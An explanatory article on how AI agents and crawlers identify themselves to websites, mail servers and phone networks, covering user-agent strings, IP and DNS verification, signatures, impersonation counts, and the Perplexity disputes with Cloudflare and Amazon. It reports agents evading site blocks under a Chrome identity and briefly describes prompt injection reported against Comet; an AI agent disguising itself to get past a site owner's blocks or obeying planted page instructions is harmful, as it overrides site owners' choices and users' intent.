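# How AI agents authenticate themselves to websites, email systems and phone networks

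## What a website, a mail server and a phone can tell about the sender

Authentication is how the receiver of a message establishes who sent it. People authenticate themselves online with passwords, and websites do so with cryptographic certificates. AI agents raise the problem again because they open web pages, send email and place phone calls over channels designed to let almost anyone contact anyone else. A shop whose website receives a request from an agent may want to know whose software sent it, and perhaps for which customer, but by default the shop learns very little.

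An agent is software, controlled by an AI model, that contacts outside services to carry out a task. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a body that maintains login standards), counts a system as an agent if it chooses its next step as it runs and then takes it, which excludes a chatbot that only produces text. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent and holds its signing keys. The user is the person whose instructions the agent acts on. When someone has ChatGPT's agent book a table at a restaurant, OpenAI is the operator and the diner is the user. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home is both operator and user.

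Many automated visitors to websites are not agents in this sense. A crawler gathers pages in bulk for its operator, to build a search index or a training set. A fetcher opens a page that might answer a question a user has just asked a chatbot. A browsing agent controls a browser, so it can click, fill in forms, log in and pay. Site owners often want to treat these differently, for instance by blocking crawlers that collect training data but admitting a fetcher that may bring a customer.

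Crawlers still account for most AI traffic to websites. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on data from the infrastructure company Cloudflare, attributes 47.6% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026 to model training and 3.7% to fetches on a user's behalf. Most of the rest came from crawlers that mix purposes. Browsing agents, which click and fill in forms, are growing fastest. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a count by the firm HUMAN Security in which their traffic rose 7,851% in a year, though a percentage that large probably reflects a tiny starting point as much as anything. These agents are also the hardest to identify. A program that uses a site's API, the interface meant for software, normally needs credentials from the site, but South observes that an agent using the visual interface bypasses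 those controls entirely.

### What each channel shows by default

A web request consists largely of headers, which are lines of text written by the client (the browser or other program making the request). One of them, the user-agent string, identifies the client. A browser's string gives its make and version, while a crawler's might give "GPTBot". The HTTP standard, published by the RFC Editor, lists uses for the string such as troubleshooting, statistics and tailoring pages to a browser's limitations. Nothing in the protocol verifies the string, so a client can identify itself as a different one. The standard advises servers to assume in that case that the user wants the pages meant for the other client.

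A false browser name used to mean only a badly laid-out page. API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, points out that the same self-chosen string now helps decide whether an AI agent may read a publisher's content. Automated clients therefore have good reason to look like ordinary browsers, and many do. According to TechnologyChecker, 78.6% of bot traffic in June 2026 gave its browser as Chrome, compared with 68.3% of human traffic. Some of those bots really were running Chrome under automatic control, so not all of them gave a false name, but the name still does little to distinguish programs from people.

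HTTP also has a From header, which holds the email address of the human responsible for the client. Under the standard, robots should send this header so that site owners can complain about excessive requests, but servers should not use it for access control, because anyone who observes a request can read the address and copy it.

The source IP address, the network address from which the request arrives, is harder to fake. The server sends its reply there, so a client that gave somebody else's address would never receive the page. But the address identifies a place on the network, not a company. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes how cloud providers share addresses among customers and reassign them over time, so a list of trusted addresses quickly goes out of date. Requests from a browsing agent on a user's laptop also come from the same address as the user's own requests.

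Email gives the receiver two sender addresses, and the sender writes both. The delivering server provides the first, called the "envelope" address, in a command named MAIL FROM, and error notices go back to that address. The second is in the From line inside the message, which the mail program displays. The two typically match, according to CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, but SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, does not require them to. Similarly, the writer of a paper letter chooses both the return address on the envelope and the letterhead inside.

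This openness was deliberate. A draft from the IETF (2023), the body that develops internet standards, explains that servers often relay mail without authentication "in order to permit unconstrained communications", meaning that strangers can write to each other. American River College's course page *Spoofing/Authentication* illustrates the drawback with an example in which Jennifer receives a message that seems to come from John, and SMTP alone gives her little way to check. Her mail server has the IP address of the server that delivered the message, but that server may belong to a large provider with millions of customers. The usual kind of encryption doesn't verify the sender either. As Portland State University's *Email Security* explains, it protects a message only on the way from one server to the next, and a forged message can travel through the same encrypted connection as a genuine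 one.

A phone shows its owner a caller's number and sometimes a name. The calling side supplies the number as data sent with the call, and GAO's *Fake Caller ID Schemes* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how false information sent this way appears on the recipient's display. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, calls deliberate falsification "spoofing". FCC's *Caller ID Spoofing* (2023) describes "neighbor spoofing", in which scammers display a local number to make an answer more likely. FCC's *Consumer Alert* (2018) warned that the call may come from overseas. The phone network connects a call whatever number the display shows, whereas a web client needs a working return address to receive a page.

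If a phone company rejected every call that displays a number other than that of the line it came from, it would block some lawful calls. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Caller ID Spoofing* gives the example of a doctor who calls from a mobile phone and lawfully displays the office number. An AI voice agent that confirms appointments for the same practice would have an equally good reason to display that number.

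### Signatures, keys and replays

All these default signals are either text that the sender chose or an address that many senders may share. A digital signature adds a signal that only one party can produce. The operator generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The operator signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key.

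RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, can be worked by hand with small numbers. Suppose an operator publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Software first condenses the message to a number, say 4.

- To sign, the operator raises 4 to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Since 4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, the signature is 16.
- To check, the receiver raises the signature to the 3rd power and again keeps the remainder. Since 16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, the result is 4, which matches the message.

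If someone alters the message in transit so that it condenses to 5, the check still yields 4, so the receiver rejects the message. With numbers this small, anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7 from those factors. Real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of 600 digits or more, which no one can factor in practice.

Checking a signature establishes only that the holder of a certain private key signed the message. An impostor can generate a key pair and label it with any company's name, so the receiver relies on where it finds the public key. In Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing web requests, and DKIM, an established one for signing email, the public key sits under a domain name such as example.com. Only someone who controls the domain can put a key there, so a successful check links the message to whoever controls example.com. STIR/SHAKEN, the system for phone calls,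 relies instead on certificates that phone companies hold. An operator can also replace its keys without changing its domain. In Web Bot Auth, Rijo notes, the web address where the key is found serves as the identity, so sites that already know the operator still recognize it as the same sender.

Anyone can register a domain name for a few dollars, including one easily mistaken for a well-known company's. A receiver that has no record of example.com can infer little about the sender from a valid signature by that domain. The scheme also assumes that the private key has been kept secret.

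An attacker can get around a signature by replaying it. Anyone who captures the message 4 and its signature 16 can send both again without knowing the 7, and the check will succeed because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who sends them. Replaying a request to read a public page does little damage beyond letting the attacker pass as the operator, but replaying an instruction to pay fifty dollars is serious. Signers therefore include more in the signed text. An expiry time limits how long a copy is useful, and the name of the intended receiver makes the copy useless elsewhere. A single-use number prevents repeats altogether, provided the receiver keeps a record of the numbers it has already seen.

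### Who sent it, is it allowed, is it harmless

If the signature is valid, the key belongs to a known operator and the message is fresh, the receiver knows who sent it. The receiver still has to decide whether to allow what the sender is attempting. South uses the standard terms for this distinction. Authentication establishes who the sender is, and authorization determines whether this agent may perform this action for this person at this time. A newspaper can be certain that a request comes from OpenAI's crawler and reject it for that reason, while admitting readers it knows nothing about.

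An airline that receives a signed request to cancel a booking may be able to confirm that a particular operator's agent sent it, but still have no evidence that the passenger asked for the cancellation. South treats authenticating the software as a separate problem from authenticating the user and recording what the user agreed to delegate. In practice the two are often not separated, because the agent acts inside the user's own logged-in session and the airline's records show a cancellation by the passenger. The white paper proposes explicit delegation, in which the agent proves what the user has authorized and remains identifiable as separate from the user.

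A site's operator can identify an agent and still be unable to predict whether it will cause harm. A well-identified crawler with permission to read a site can overload it, which is why the HTTP standard has robots leave a contact address. An agent with a genuine user and a valid login can misread an instruction and order a hundred chairs when the user wanted ten. Identity helps afterwards, because the operator knows whom to block or bill.

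### Where the checks run, and how much traffic they face

Much of the checking of web traffic happens before a request reaches the website's own server. A content delivery network is a set of servers in many cities that sits between websites and their visitors. The site owner points the site's domain name to the network, and each visitor connects to a nearby server. That server answers from a stored copy if it has one, and otherwise passes the request to the owner's server. Cloudflare, which runs one of the largest of these networks, reported a presence in 330 cities and an average of 81 million web requests per second (Cloudflare, 2025). *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), a post on the company's blog, reports that more than 20% of the web sits behind its network.

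Such a network is best known for making sites faster, but it is also well placed to screen visitors. It receives each request first, directly from the client's address, and can refuse it before the owner's server does any work. It can also compare a client's behavior across many sites, while a single owner sees only one. Rijo notes that a shared network fetches an operator's public key once and uses it to check signatures for all the sites behind it. A small site can therefore change a setting instead of maintaining its own verification software. However, this arrangement gives a few companies a lot of influence over which automated visitors count as legitimate. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in that decision because it is also building a market in which AI companies pay for content.

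Many sites have no visible defense against bots. TechnologyChecker scanned 29.9 million live business domains in September 2026 and detected an anti-bot product on about 19% of them. The scan found reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs, on well over half of those.

Bots made 35.5% of all web requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's reading of Radar, Cloudflare's public traffic data. The provisional figure for September alone was 36.2%, but the bot share jumped about two percentage points on September 24, on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies traffic, so the quarterly figure is more reliable.

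A much higher number from Radar, 57.4%, circulated widely in 2026 as proof that bots had overtaken people. PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing, traces it to HTML traffic, meaning requests for web pages themselves, in the seven days ending June 5. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* page charts the split between bots and humans, and a filter added in May shows this split for each type of content (Cloudflare, 2026). The gap probably arises because a person's browser also requests a page's images, scripts and fonts, while many crawlers take only the text. People can then make most of the requests even though bots open most of the pages. Weiss and colleagues don't distinguish page requests from all requests when they write that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human.

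Neither percentage measures the number of visitors. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen remarks that one question to a research agent can set off about 20 searches, so a single person may appear in the data as a burst of bot requests. The counts also depend on recognizing bots. Osmonbekov explains that detection systems register traffic that declares itself automated or matches a known pattern, but browsing agents that imitate human behavior routinely evade detection and are counted as human.

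## Checking a crawler by its name and address: Googlebot and GPTBot

A site owner who finds an unfamiliar visitor in the server's log usually starts with the user-agent string. Requests from GPTBot, the crawler with which OpenAI gathers training data, carry a string that begins like this and ends with the address of a page about the crawler:

`Mozilla/5.0 AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko); compatible; GPTBot/1.4`

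Only the last part identifies the sender, and the rest is left over from the history of browsers. In the 1990s some sites sent their better pages only to Netscape's browser, code-named Mozilla, so rival browsers put "Mozilla" in their own strings, and nearly all still do. Version numbers can mislead too. The programmer Simon Willison noted in 2009 that Opera 10 would give its version as 9.80 because badly written scripts couldn't handle two-digit version numbers.

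Crawler operators also put browser details in their user-agent strings. The string for OpenAI's search crawler lists a version of Chrome running on a Mac. One of Google's strings for Google-Agent, which its AI agents use, describes a Nexus 5X, a phone from 2015. Operators probably include these details to receive the same page as a person with a browser, and the real name still appears in the string. Someone running a scraper can copy the whole string to make it look like a crawler that the site welcomes.

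### The names and what robots.txt does with them

The large AI companies now publish separate names for separate jobs, so that a site can treat them differently.

| Operator | Training | Search index | Fetches for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | Google-Extended (a name for robots.txt rules) | Googlebot | Google-Agent, Google-NotebookLM |
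| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher |

Site owners use these names in robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site with rules for automated visitors. Search Engine World, a site for webmasters, gives an example for a publisher that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but not in OpenAI's training data:

```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
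Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. Many publishers treat training crawlers and search crawlers differently. Wright's *Verify GPTBot IP* cites an analysis of 7,870 robots.txt files from popular sites in June 2026, in which 17.6% blocked GPTBot and 6.6% blocked OAI-SearchBot. According to the marketing agency Stan Ventures, a rule for Google-Extended keeps a site's content out of Google's AI products while Google still crawls and ranks the site for Search. Meta separates these uses less clearly, since it uses Meta-ExternalAgent both to train models and to index content for its products.

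The four companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a bot fetches a page for a user. Anthropic applies it to all three of its bots, including Claude-User. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, and Meta says Meta-ExternalFetcher may bypass it. OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. In December 2025, according to PPC Land, it dropped its earlier commitment to follow them. The argument for ignoring the file is that a person asked for the page, much as if they had clicked a link. A publisher who disagrees has to block the request at the server, which must be able to recognize it.

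On October 30, 2026, Anthropic began to honor a general "no AI training" signal, which lets site owners opt out without naming every training crawler. A rule that names ClaudeBot takes precedence over the signal. OpenAI also plans to support the signal, but Search Engine World advises publishers to keep their GPTBot rules until it does. robots.txt only expresses the site owner's wishes, and an impostor can ignore it.

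### From address to name and back

DNS, the internet's directory, normally turns a name into an address. It can also turn an address into a name, because whoever controls a block of addresses can record a name for each one. Google's verification page describes a method that uses both lookups, called forward-confirmed reverse DNS. Suppose the log shows a request from 66.249.66.1 with Googlebot's name in the user-agent string.

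1. The site owner looks up the name recorded for the address. The software reverses the four numbers, because domain names put the most specific part first, and adds a special ending to get 1.66.249.66.in-addr.arpa. The answer is crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
2. The owner checks that this name belongs to googlebot.com or another domain that Google documents. The ending is what counts. A name like googlebot.com.example.net fails, because the owner of example.net can create it.
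3. The owner looks up crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com in the ordinary direction. The answer is 66.249.66.1, which matches the log, so the request came from Google.

The reverse lookup proves little without the forward lookup. A spammer who controls the address 203.0.113.7 can record its name as crawl-203-0-113-7.googlebot.com, as Google (2006) pointed out when it introduced the method. But only Google decides which addresses names under googlebot.com point to, so the forward lookup will return no address or a different one, and the check will fail.

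Webmasters had asked for a plain list of addresses instead. Google declined at the time because it had moved Googlebot to new addresses a couple of years earlier and struggled to alert everyone who had the old ones in their settings. With DNS, Google can update the records itself and site owners don't have to change anything. Google now publishes lists as well, and recommends them for checking traffic in bulk.

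The method proves less if outsiders can run machines under an accepted domain. Google's instructions also accept googleusercontent.com, which covers, for example, a customer's website on Google's cloud that retrieves a news feed for its users. The tool that accompanies Centinel Analytica's *Is that request really Googlebot?* rejects that domain because any machine rented from Google Cloud has a name there, so a scraper on such a machine would pass all three steps if the domain were accepted.

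### Looking up GPTBot in a list of ranges

OpenAI documents no host names for its crawlers, so a site owner can't check GPTBot with reverse and forward DNS lookups. Centinel Analytica, which sells bot detection, checked the operators' documentation in October 2026 and found only address lists for the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral. It found both address lists and host names for those of Apple and Microsoft.

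OpenAI publishes GPTBot's addresses in a file, gptbot.json, which held 21 ranges in August 2026, according to PPC Land. DataFast's *GPTBot* page lists 132.196.86.0/24 as one of them. Each address has 32 binary digits, written as four numbers that each represent eight digits. The "/24" means that the first 24 digits are fixed and the last eight can vary, so the range contains the 256 addresses from 132.196.86.0 to 132.196.86.255. A request that uses GPTBot's name and comes from 132.196.86.40 therefore passes the check.

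Another range on the list, 172.182.202.0/25, fixes one more binary digit, so it contains only 128 addresses, ending at 172.182.202.127. A request from 172.182.202.200 is outside this range, even though the first three numbers match. The software then checks the remaining ranges, and the request fails if none contains its address.

DataFast, an analytics service, checks the name first and then the address. Wright recommends checking the address first, to confirm that the request comes from OpenAI, and then the name, to see which of OpenAI's crawlers sent it. Both orders give the same result, but Wright's makes it clearer what each check proves. Several address ranges appear in the lists for both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, so an address alone can't distinguish training from search. A publisher who blocks GPTBot's addresses at the firewall will also block some of the visits that keep the site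 in ChatGPT's search results. Anthropic warns that blocking its crawlers' addresses also prevents them from reading the site's robots.txt.

### How the checks fail

The most common failure is that websites don't perform these checks. For *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent requests with ChatGPT-User's user-agent string to 698,214 websites. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses for ChatGPT-User, so any of the sites could have detected the fake, but 79.7% let it in and 17.8% stopped it. The test doesn't quite establish DataDome's conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a real AI agent from an impostor, because a site that is open to everybody has no reason to check names on its public pages. Some of the sites that refused the requests may also block the real ChatGPT-User. The result is more worrying for sites that give well-known bots privileges,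 such as higher request limits.

Other sites check the address too loosely. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) found that all genuine ChatGPT-User requests came from a network of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which many other customers also use. Nearly all the requests that HUMAN Security classed as false came from the same network, so a site that checks only whether a ChatGPT-User request comes from Azure admits both kinds. Some of the suspect addresses were very close to OpenAI's own. OpenAI's list included the addresses from 40.84.221.208 to 40.84.221.239, and over 14,000 suspect requests came from 40.84.221.0.

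Comparing the address exactly with the list solves that problem only while the list is right. In *ChatGPT / openai bot*, a webmaster forum post, SumGuy (2024) complained of a visit by ChatGPT-User from "a completely anonymous" Microsoft address, 40.84.221.231, with no host name. That address is inside the second of the two ranges, so the visitor was probably genuine.

Address lists can also lag behind the crawlers. GPTBot's file was still dated October 30, 2025 when PPC Land described it in August 2026. If OpenAI adds machines before it updates the file, site owners will reject real requests, so Wright treats a missing address as inconclusive. OpenAI documented its advertising crawler, OAI-AdsBot, in late April 2026 but published no addresses for it until May 12. Early in 2026, PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* reported that site owners had no reliable way to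 confirm that a request came from ClaudeBot. Anthropic has since published a list of addresses.

The opposite error occurs when a cloud provider reassigns an address that is still on an operator's list. Until the operator removes the address and a site downloads the updated list, the next customer to get the address can pass as the crawler on that site. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a page for companies whose systems receive connections from its products, advises them to fetch the lists regularly and update their settings automatically. Ranges that site owners copy by hand can go out of date, a problem webmasters also had with Googlebot's addresses before 2006.

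An operator can avoid sharing addresses by reserving some for its crawler alone, but it must pay for them even when the crawler is idle, and it needs more of them if it crawls from many locations. Google runs its crawlers from data centers around the world and can easily afford this. For a small company whose agent runs on whichever cloud machine is available, a stable address range may cost more than the agent is worth. An agent that runs on the user's own computer has no range to publish.

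A request whose name and address match can still be malicious. DataDome reports that attackers used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web request, and Meta's crawler to scan for security holes. These requests would have passed an address check. OpenAI cautions that its address ranges identify its network, not a particular user.

### How many requests carry a false name

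DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) counts 16.4 million requests from impersonators of Meta-ExternalAgent and 7.9 million from impersonators of ChatGPT-User, apparently in February 2026 alone. These are small shares of the traffic. The network that DataDome monitors received 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4%, so the rates for the other two must have been lower.

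DataDome's report doesn't explain how the company decided that a request was false. Elsewhere, DataDome describes comparing agents with their operators' published infrastructure, checking signatures where they exist and then analyzing behavior, so it probably relied heavily on the address check. The company also has an interest in the result, which it announced in a press release promoting its bot protection (DataDome, 2026).

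HUMAN Security, which sells similar products, describes its method more fully. It compared two weeks of requests from July 2025 that named any of 16 AI crawlers with the strings and network details in the operators' documentation, and classed 5.7% of the requests as false. About one in six ChatGPT-User requests were false, or 2 million a day beside 10.1 million genuine ones. False requests under all 16 names totalled only slightly more than 2 million a day, so almost all the impersonation in the study involved ChatGPT-User.

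For that one name, HUMAN Security's rate is at least six times DataDome's. The two companies protect different websites and took their measurements half a year apart, so a few large scraping campaigns could explain the gap. Some of HUMAN Security's "false" requests may also have come from OpenAI machines that weren't on the list yet, especially the requests from neighboring addresses in the same cloud. But the false traffic stayed close to 2 million requests every day, while the genuine traffic rose and fell with people's use of ChatGPT. Unlisted machines serving the same people should have shown the same rise and fall.

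The false requests mostly came from scrapers. Scrapers copied one luxury property listing more than 54,000 times, and HUMAN Security suspects rival estate agents were responsible. Impostors also use Googlebot's name. On the median site in Centinel Analytica's data, one in seven requests with that name did not come from Google.

More recent reports contain little about impersonation. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) warns that it continues but gives no new counts. The third-quarter report, as summarized by Pogorelec (2026) in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, focuses on traffic volume. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents that quarter, 41.5% more than in the previous one, and two Meta crawlers made half of them.

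### Why operators still recommend address checks

Despite these weaknesses, an exact address check stops most of the impostors that HUMAN Security describes. In one campaign, an attacker sent more than 7,000 requests a day to a blog about AI from over 10,000 addresses, mostly posing as fetchers from Perplexity, Mistral and OpenAI. Blocking addresses one by one would have been ineffective because 61% of them sent only one or two requests. Checking each address against the operators' lists catches such requests at the first attempt.

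The check is also easy for both sides. The operator publishes a file or some DNS records and doesn't have to alter its crawler. A site owner can check old logs as easily as live requests, and Google considers manual lookups sufficient for most purposes. Meta describes addresses as "more secure" than user-agent strings for deciding which crawlers to admit. A company that wants its crawlers admitted therefore has a good reason to publish their addresses. In *IP Range for Bot Detection Allow list*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, Julian explained that his site was blocking OpenAI's bots only because it couldn't verify their addresses, until he found the lists.

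Cloudflare maintains a list of verified bots, so its customers don't have to run these checks themselves. Akamai, which also runs a large content delivery network, calls detecting well-behaved bots "a game of guesswork" that takes considerable maintenance. It advises identifying them by at least two factors. DataDome, in its second-quarter report, treats address checks and signed requests as the minimum.

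These checks require a name in the request that the site can compare with a list. Pogorelec notes that site owners can't use the published names to control AI agents that use an ordinary browser and don't send those names. DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from browser-based agents in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August. If such an agent sends only Chrome's standard user-agent string, the site has no operator's list to check.

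## Agents that did not identify themselves: Perplexity's crawler and Comet

Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from web pages, has faced two disputes over software that looked to websites like an ordinary Chrome browser. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused it of identifying its crawler as Chrome when fetching pages from sites that had blocked its bots. That November Amazon sued over Comet, a Perplexity browser with a built-in assistant that can shop for users.

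### Cloudflare's test with unlisted domains

Perplexity publishes names for two bots: PerplexityBot, which builds its search index, and Perplexity-User, which fetches pages to answer a user's question. Some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity still answered questions from their pages after they had barred it in robots.txt and blocked both bots at the firewall. Corral, Singhal and colleagues report in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Cloudflare investigated and found the firewall was stopping both bots on those pages, so Perplexity had to be getting the content some other way.

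To find out how, Cloudflare bought several new domains, which it did not publicize and no search engine had indexed. The robots.txt file on each site disallowed all bots, and firewall rules blocked Perplexity's two declared bots. Cloudflare then asked Perplexity about the domains and received detailed answers about their contents. After the firewall stopped the declared bot, requests arrived from addresses outside Perplexity's published list, with a user-agent string for Chrome 124 on a Mac. When Cloudflare blocked those requests too, Perplexity used other websites instead, and its answers became vaguer.

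The team ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, which barred it from the site, and stopped. When the team removed that rule but served a block page, ChatGPT-User stopped again, and no other client requested the content. The robots.txt result might be different now, because OpenAI dropped its commitment to follow those rules for ChatGPT-User four months after the test. The block page is the better test of honest identification because it shows whether a blocked bot returns under another name.

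Across its network, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day under Perplexity-User's name and attributed another 3 to 6 million a day to the undeclared client, on tens of thousands of domains. If those figures are right, between 11% and 23% of these requests carried a false name. But the estimate is much less certain than the result on the test domains, where the team knew which questions it had asked. Elsewhere, Cloudflare had to recognize the client by its technical traits (fingerprinting), and Corral and colleagues describe their method only as a combination of machine learning and network signals.

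Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, whose operators are supposed to identify themselves honestly. It also added the undeclared client's traits to a rule that customers, including those on free plans, can use to block AI crawlers.

### Perplexity's reply

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for someone else's traffic. The Verge Today's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report* quotes Perplexity's claim that the 3 to 6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for AI agents. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only "occasionally". A mix-up is plausible, because a fingerprint that matches BrowserBase's browsers would match them whichever customer was using them. That could explain the daily volume, but not how Perplexity could describe pages on the test domains. If BrowserBase fetched those pages,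 it presumably did so for Perplexity.

Perplexity also argued that it had not been crawling. Its *Agents or Bots* (2025) contrasts AI assistants with the bots of the early web, which indexed sites or collected data under rules set by site owners. Perplexity said that its agents act only when a user makes a specific request and fetch only what they need to fulfill it, which is the usual argument for exempting such software from robots.txt. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* (2025) quotes Perplexity calling Cloudflare's systems "fundamentally inadequate".

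Cloudflare's own experiment supports Perplexity on this point. The team's questions triggered the visits to the test domains, so Perplexity was fetching pages for a user. Corral and colleagues still call the software a crawler throughout.

Still, the argument is a better justification for ignoring robots.txt than for evading a firewall. Publishers can block such fetchers by name at the server, as Cloudflare's customers had done with Perplexity-User. Even if a person's question is a good reason to visit a page, it is hard to see why the fetcher should identify itself as Chrome.

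### What Amazon receives when Comet shops

Comet's assistant works through the user's browser. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, divides Comet into three parts: a conventional browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside the browser, and AI models on Perplexity's servers. For example, a user who is logged in to Amazon might ask the assistant to buy a pack of batteries.

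1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant captures the page as a screenshot or as HTML, the code that describes it, and sends this to Perplexity's servers with the user's instruction.
3. The models choose the next step, such as opening a certain product, and the servers send it back to the assistant.
4. The assistant carries out the step in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon.

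The cycle repeats until the assistant has placed the order. Perplexity's servers receive what is on the page but never contact Amazon. According to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*, Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity made no direct requests.

Amazon therefore receives the request from the user's home internet address. The request also contains the user's login cookie, a string of characters that Amazon sent to the browser at login. The browser returns the cookie with each later request so that Amazon recognizes the customer without asking for the password again. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* explains that Perplexity built Comet on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and that Comet sends Chrome's user-agent string.

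All three signals are the same whether the user or the assistant clicks. The cookie is genuine and correctly identifies the account in use. Amazon can therefore tell the two apart only by what the assistant declares about itself and by how it behaves, for example how fast it moves through the pages.

Comet's assistant could identify itself with a simple technical change. Microsoft's Edge, which is also built on Chromium, adds its own name to its user-agent string. The assistant would need its own label, because people also use Comet by hand and Amazon could not tell from the browser's name alone whether a person or the assistant was shopping. Anyone could copy that label, but an impostor would gain nothing from it while Amazon refuses such agents. Copying would become a problem if Amazon gave certain agents privileges.

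An operator has little reason to identify its agent to a site that will then block it. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block its assistant, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

### Amazon's complaint and Perplexity's defense

Amazon's objections began before Comet. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, Perplexity agreed to stop. Comet places orders through each customer's own account.

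Amazon noticed the assistant in its store in the summer of 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. According to Kaba, Perplexity refused. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which draws on the complaint, reports that a Perplexity executive denied that Comet was "agentic", although the company marketed it that way. On August 19 Amazon put up a barrier to keep the assistant out of customers' accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon could recognize the assistant even though it did not identify itself, but only after an investigation, which Kaba complains Amazon had to start again after the update.

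Kaba's letter accuses Perplexity of "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". That is strong wording for using the user-agent string that comes with Chromium, but by October 2025 Perplexity had known for months that Amazon wanted a different one. According to the letter, Amazon wants this so that it can monitor agents and restrict those that serve its customers badly. Amazon complains, for example, that Comet's assistant doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. The letter also cites reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which text planted on a web page or in a link gives the AI model instructions that the user never intended.

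Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also has a commercial interest. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) notes that Amazon is developing its own shopping assistants, and Perplexity accuses it of caring more about showing people advertisements.

Perplexity argues that the assistant acts as the user. In a post quoted by CX Dive, it said that Amazon doesn't believe in people's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf". According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, Perplexity argued on appeal that it doesn't access Amazon when someone shops with Comet, just as Apple doesn't when someone shops with its Safari browser. It added that even if the court disagreed, the account holders had authorized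 the assistant to use their accounts. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon instead described the users as intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon's store.

The Safari comparison is right about where the requests come from, but it is less convincing about who decides what they contain, because Safari doesn't choose which batteries to buy. The comparison with an employee fits better. If a human assistant orders from the boss's computer under the boss's login, the shop also can't tell who placed the order. Few people would call that hacking, though the shop might still have a rule against it.

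### The rulings from March to September 2026

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store until the case was decided. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she reasoned that Amazon had not authorized the access and that its customers' permission didn't change that. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order on the day it was due to take effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

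On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction against Perplexity. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" as referring to a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because only the user's browser communicated with them. The same design makes it hard for Amazon to distinguish the assistant from its user.

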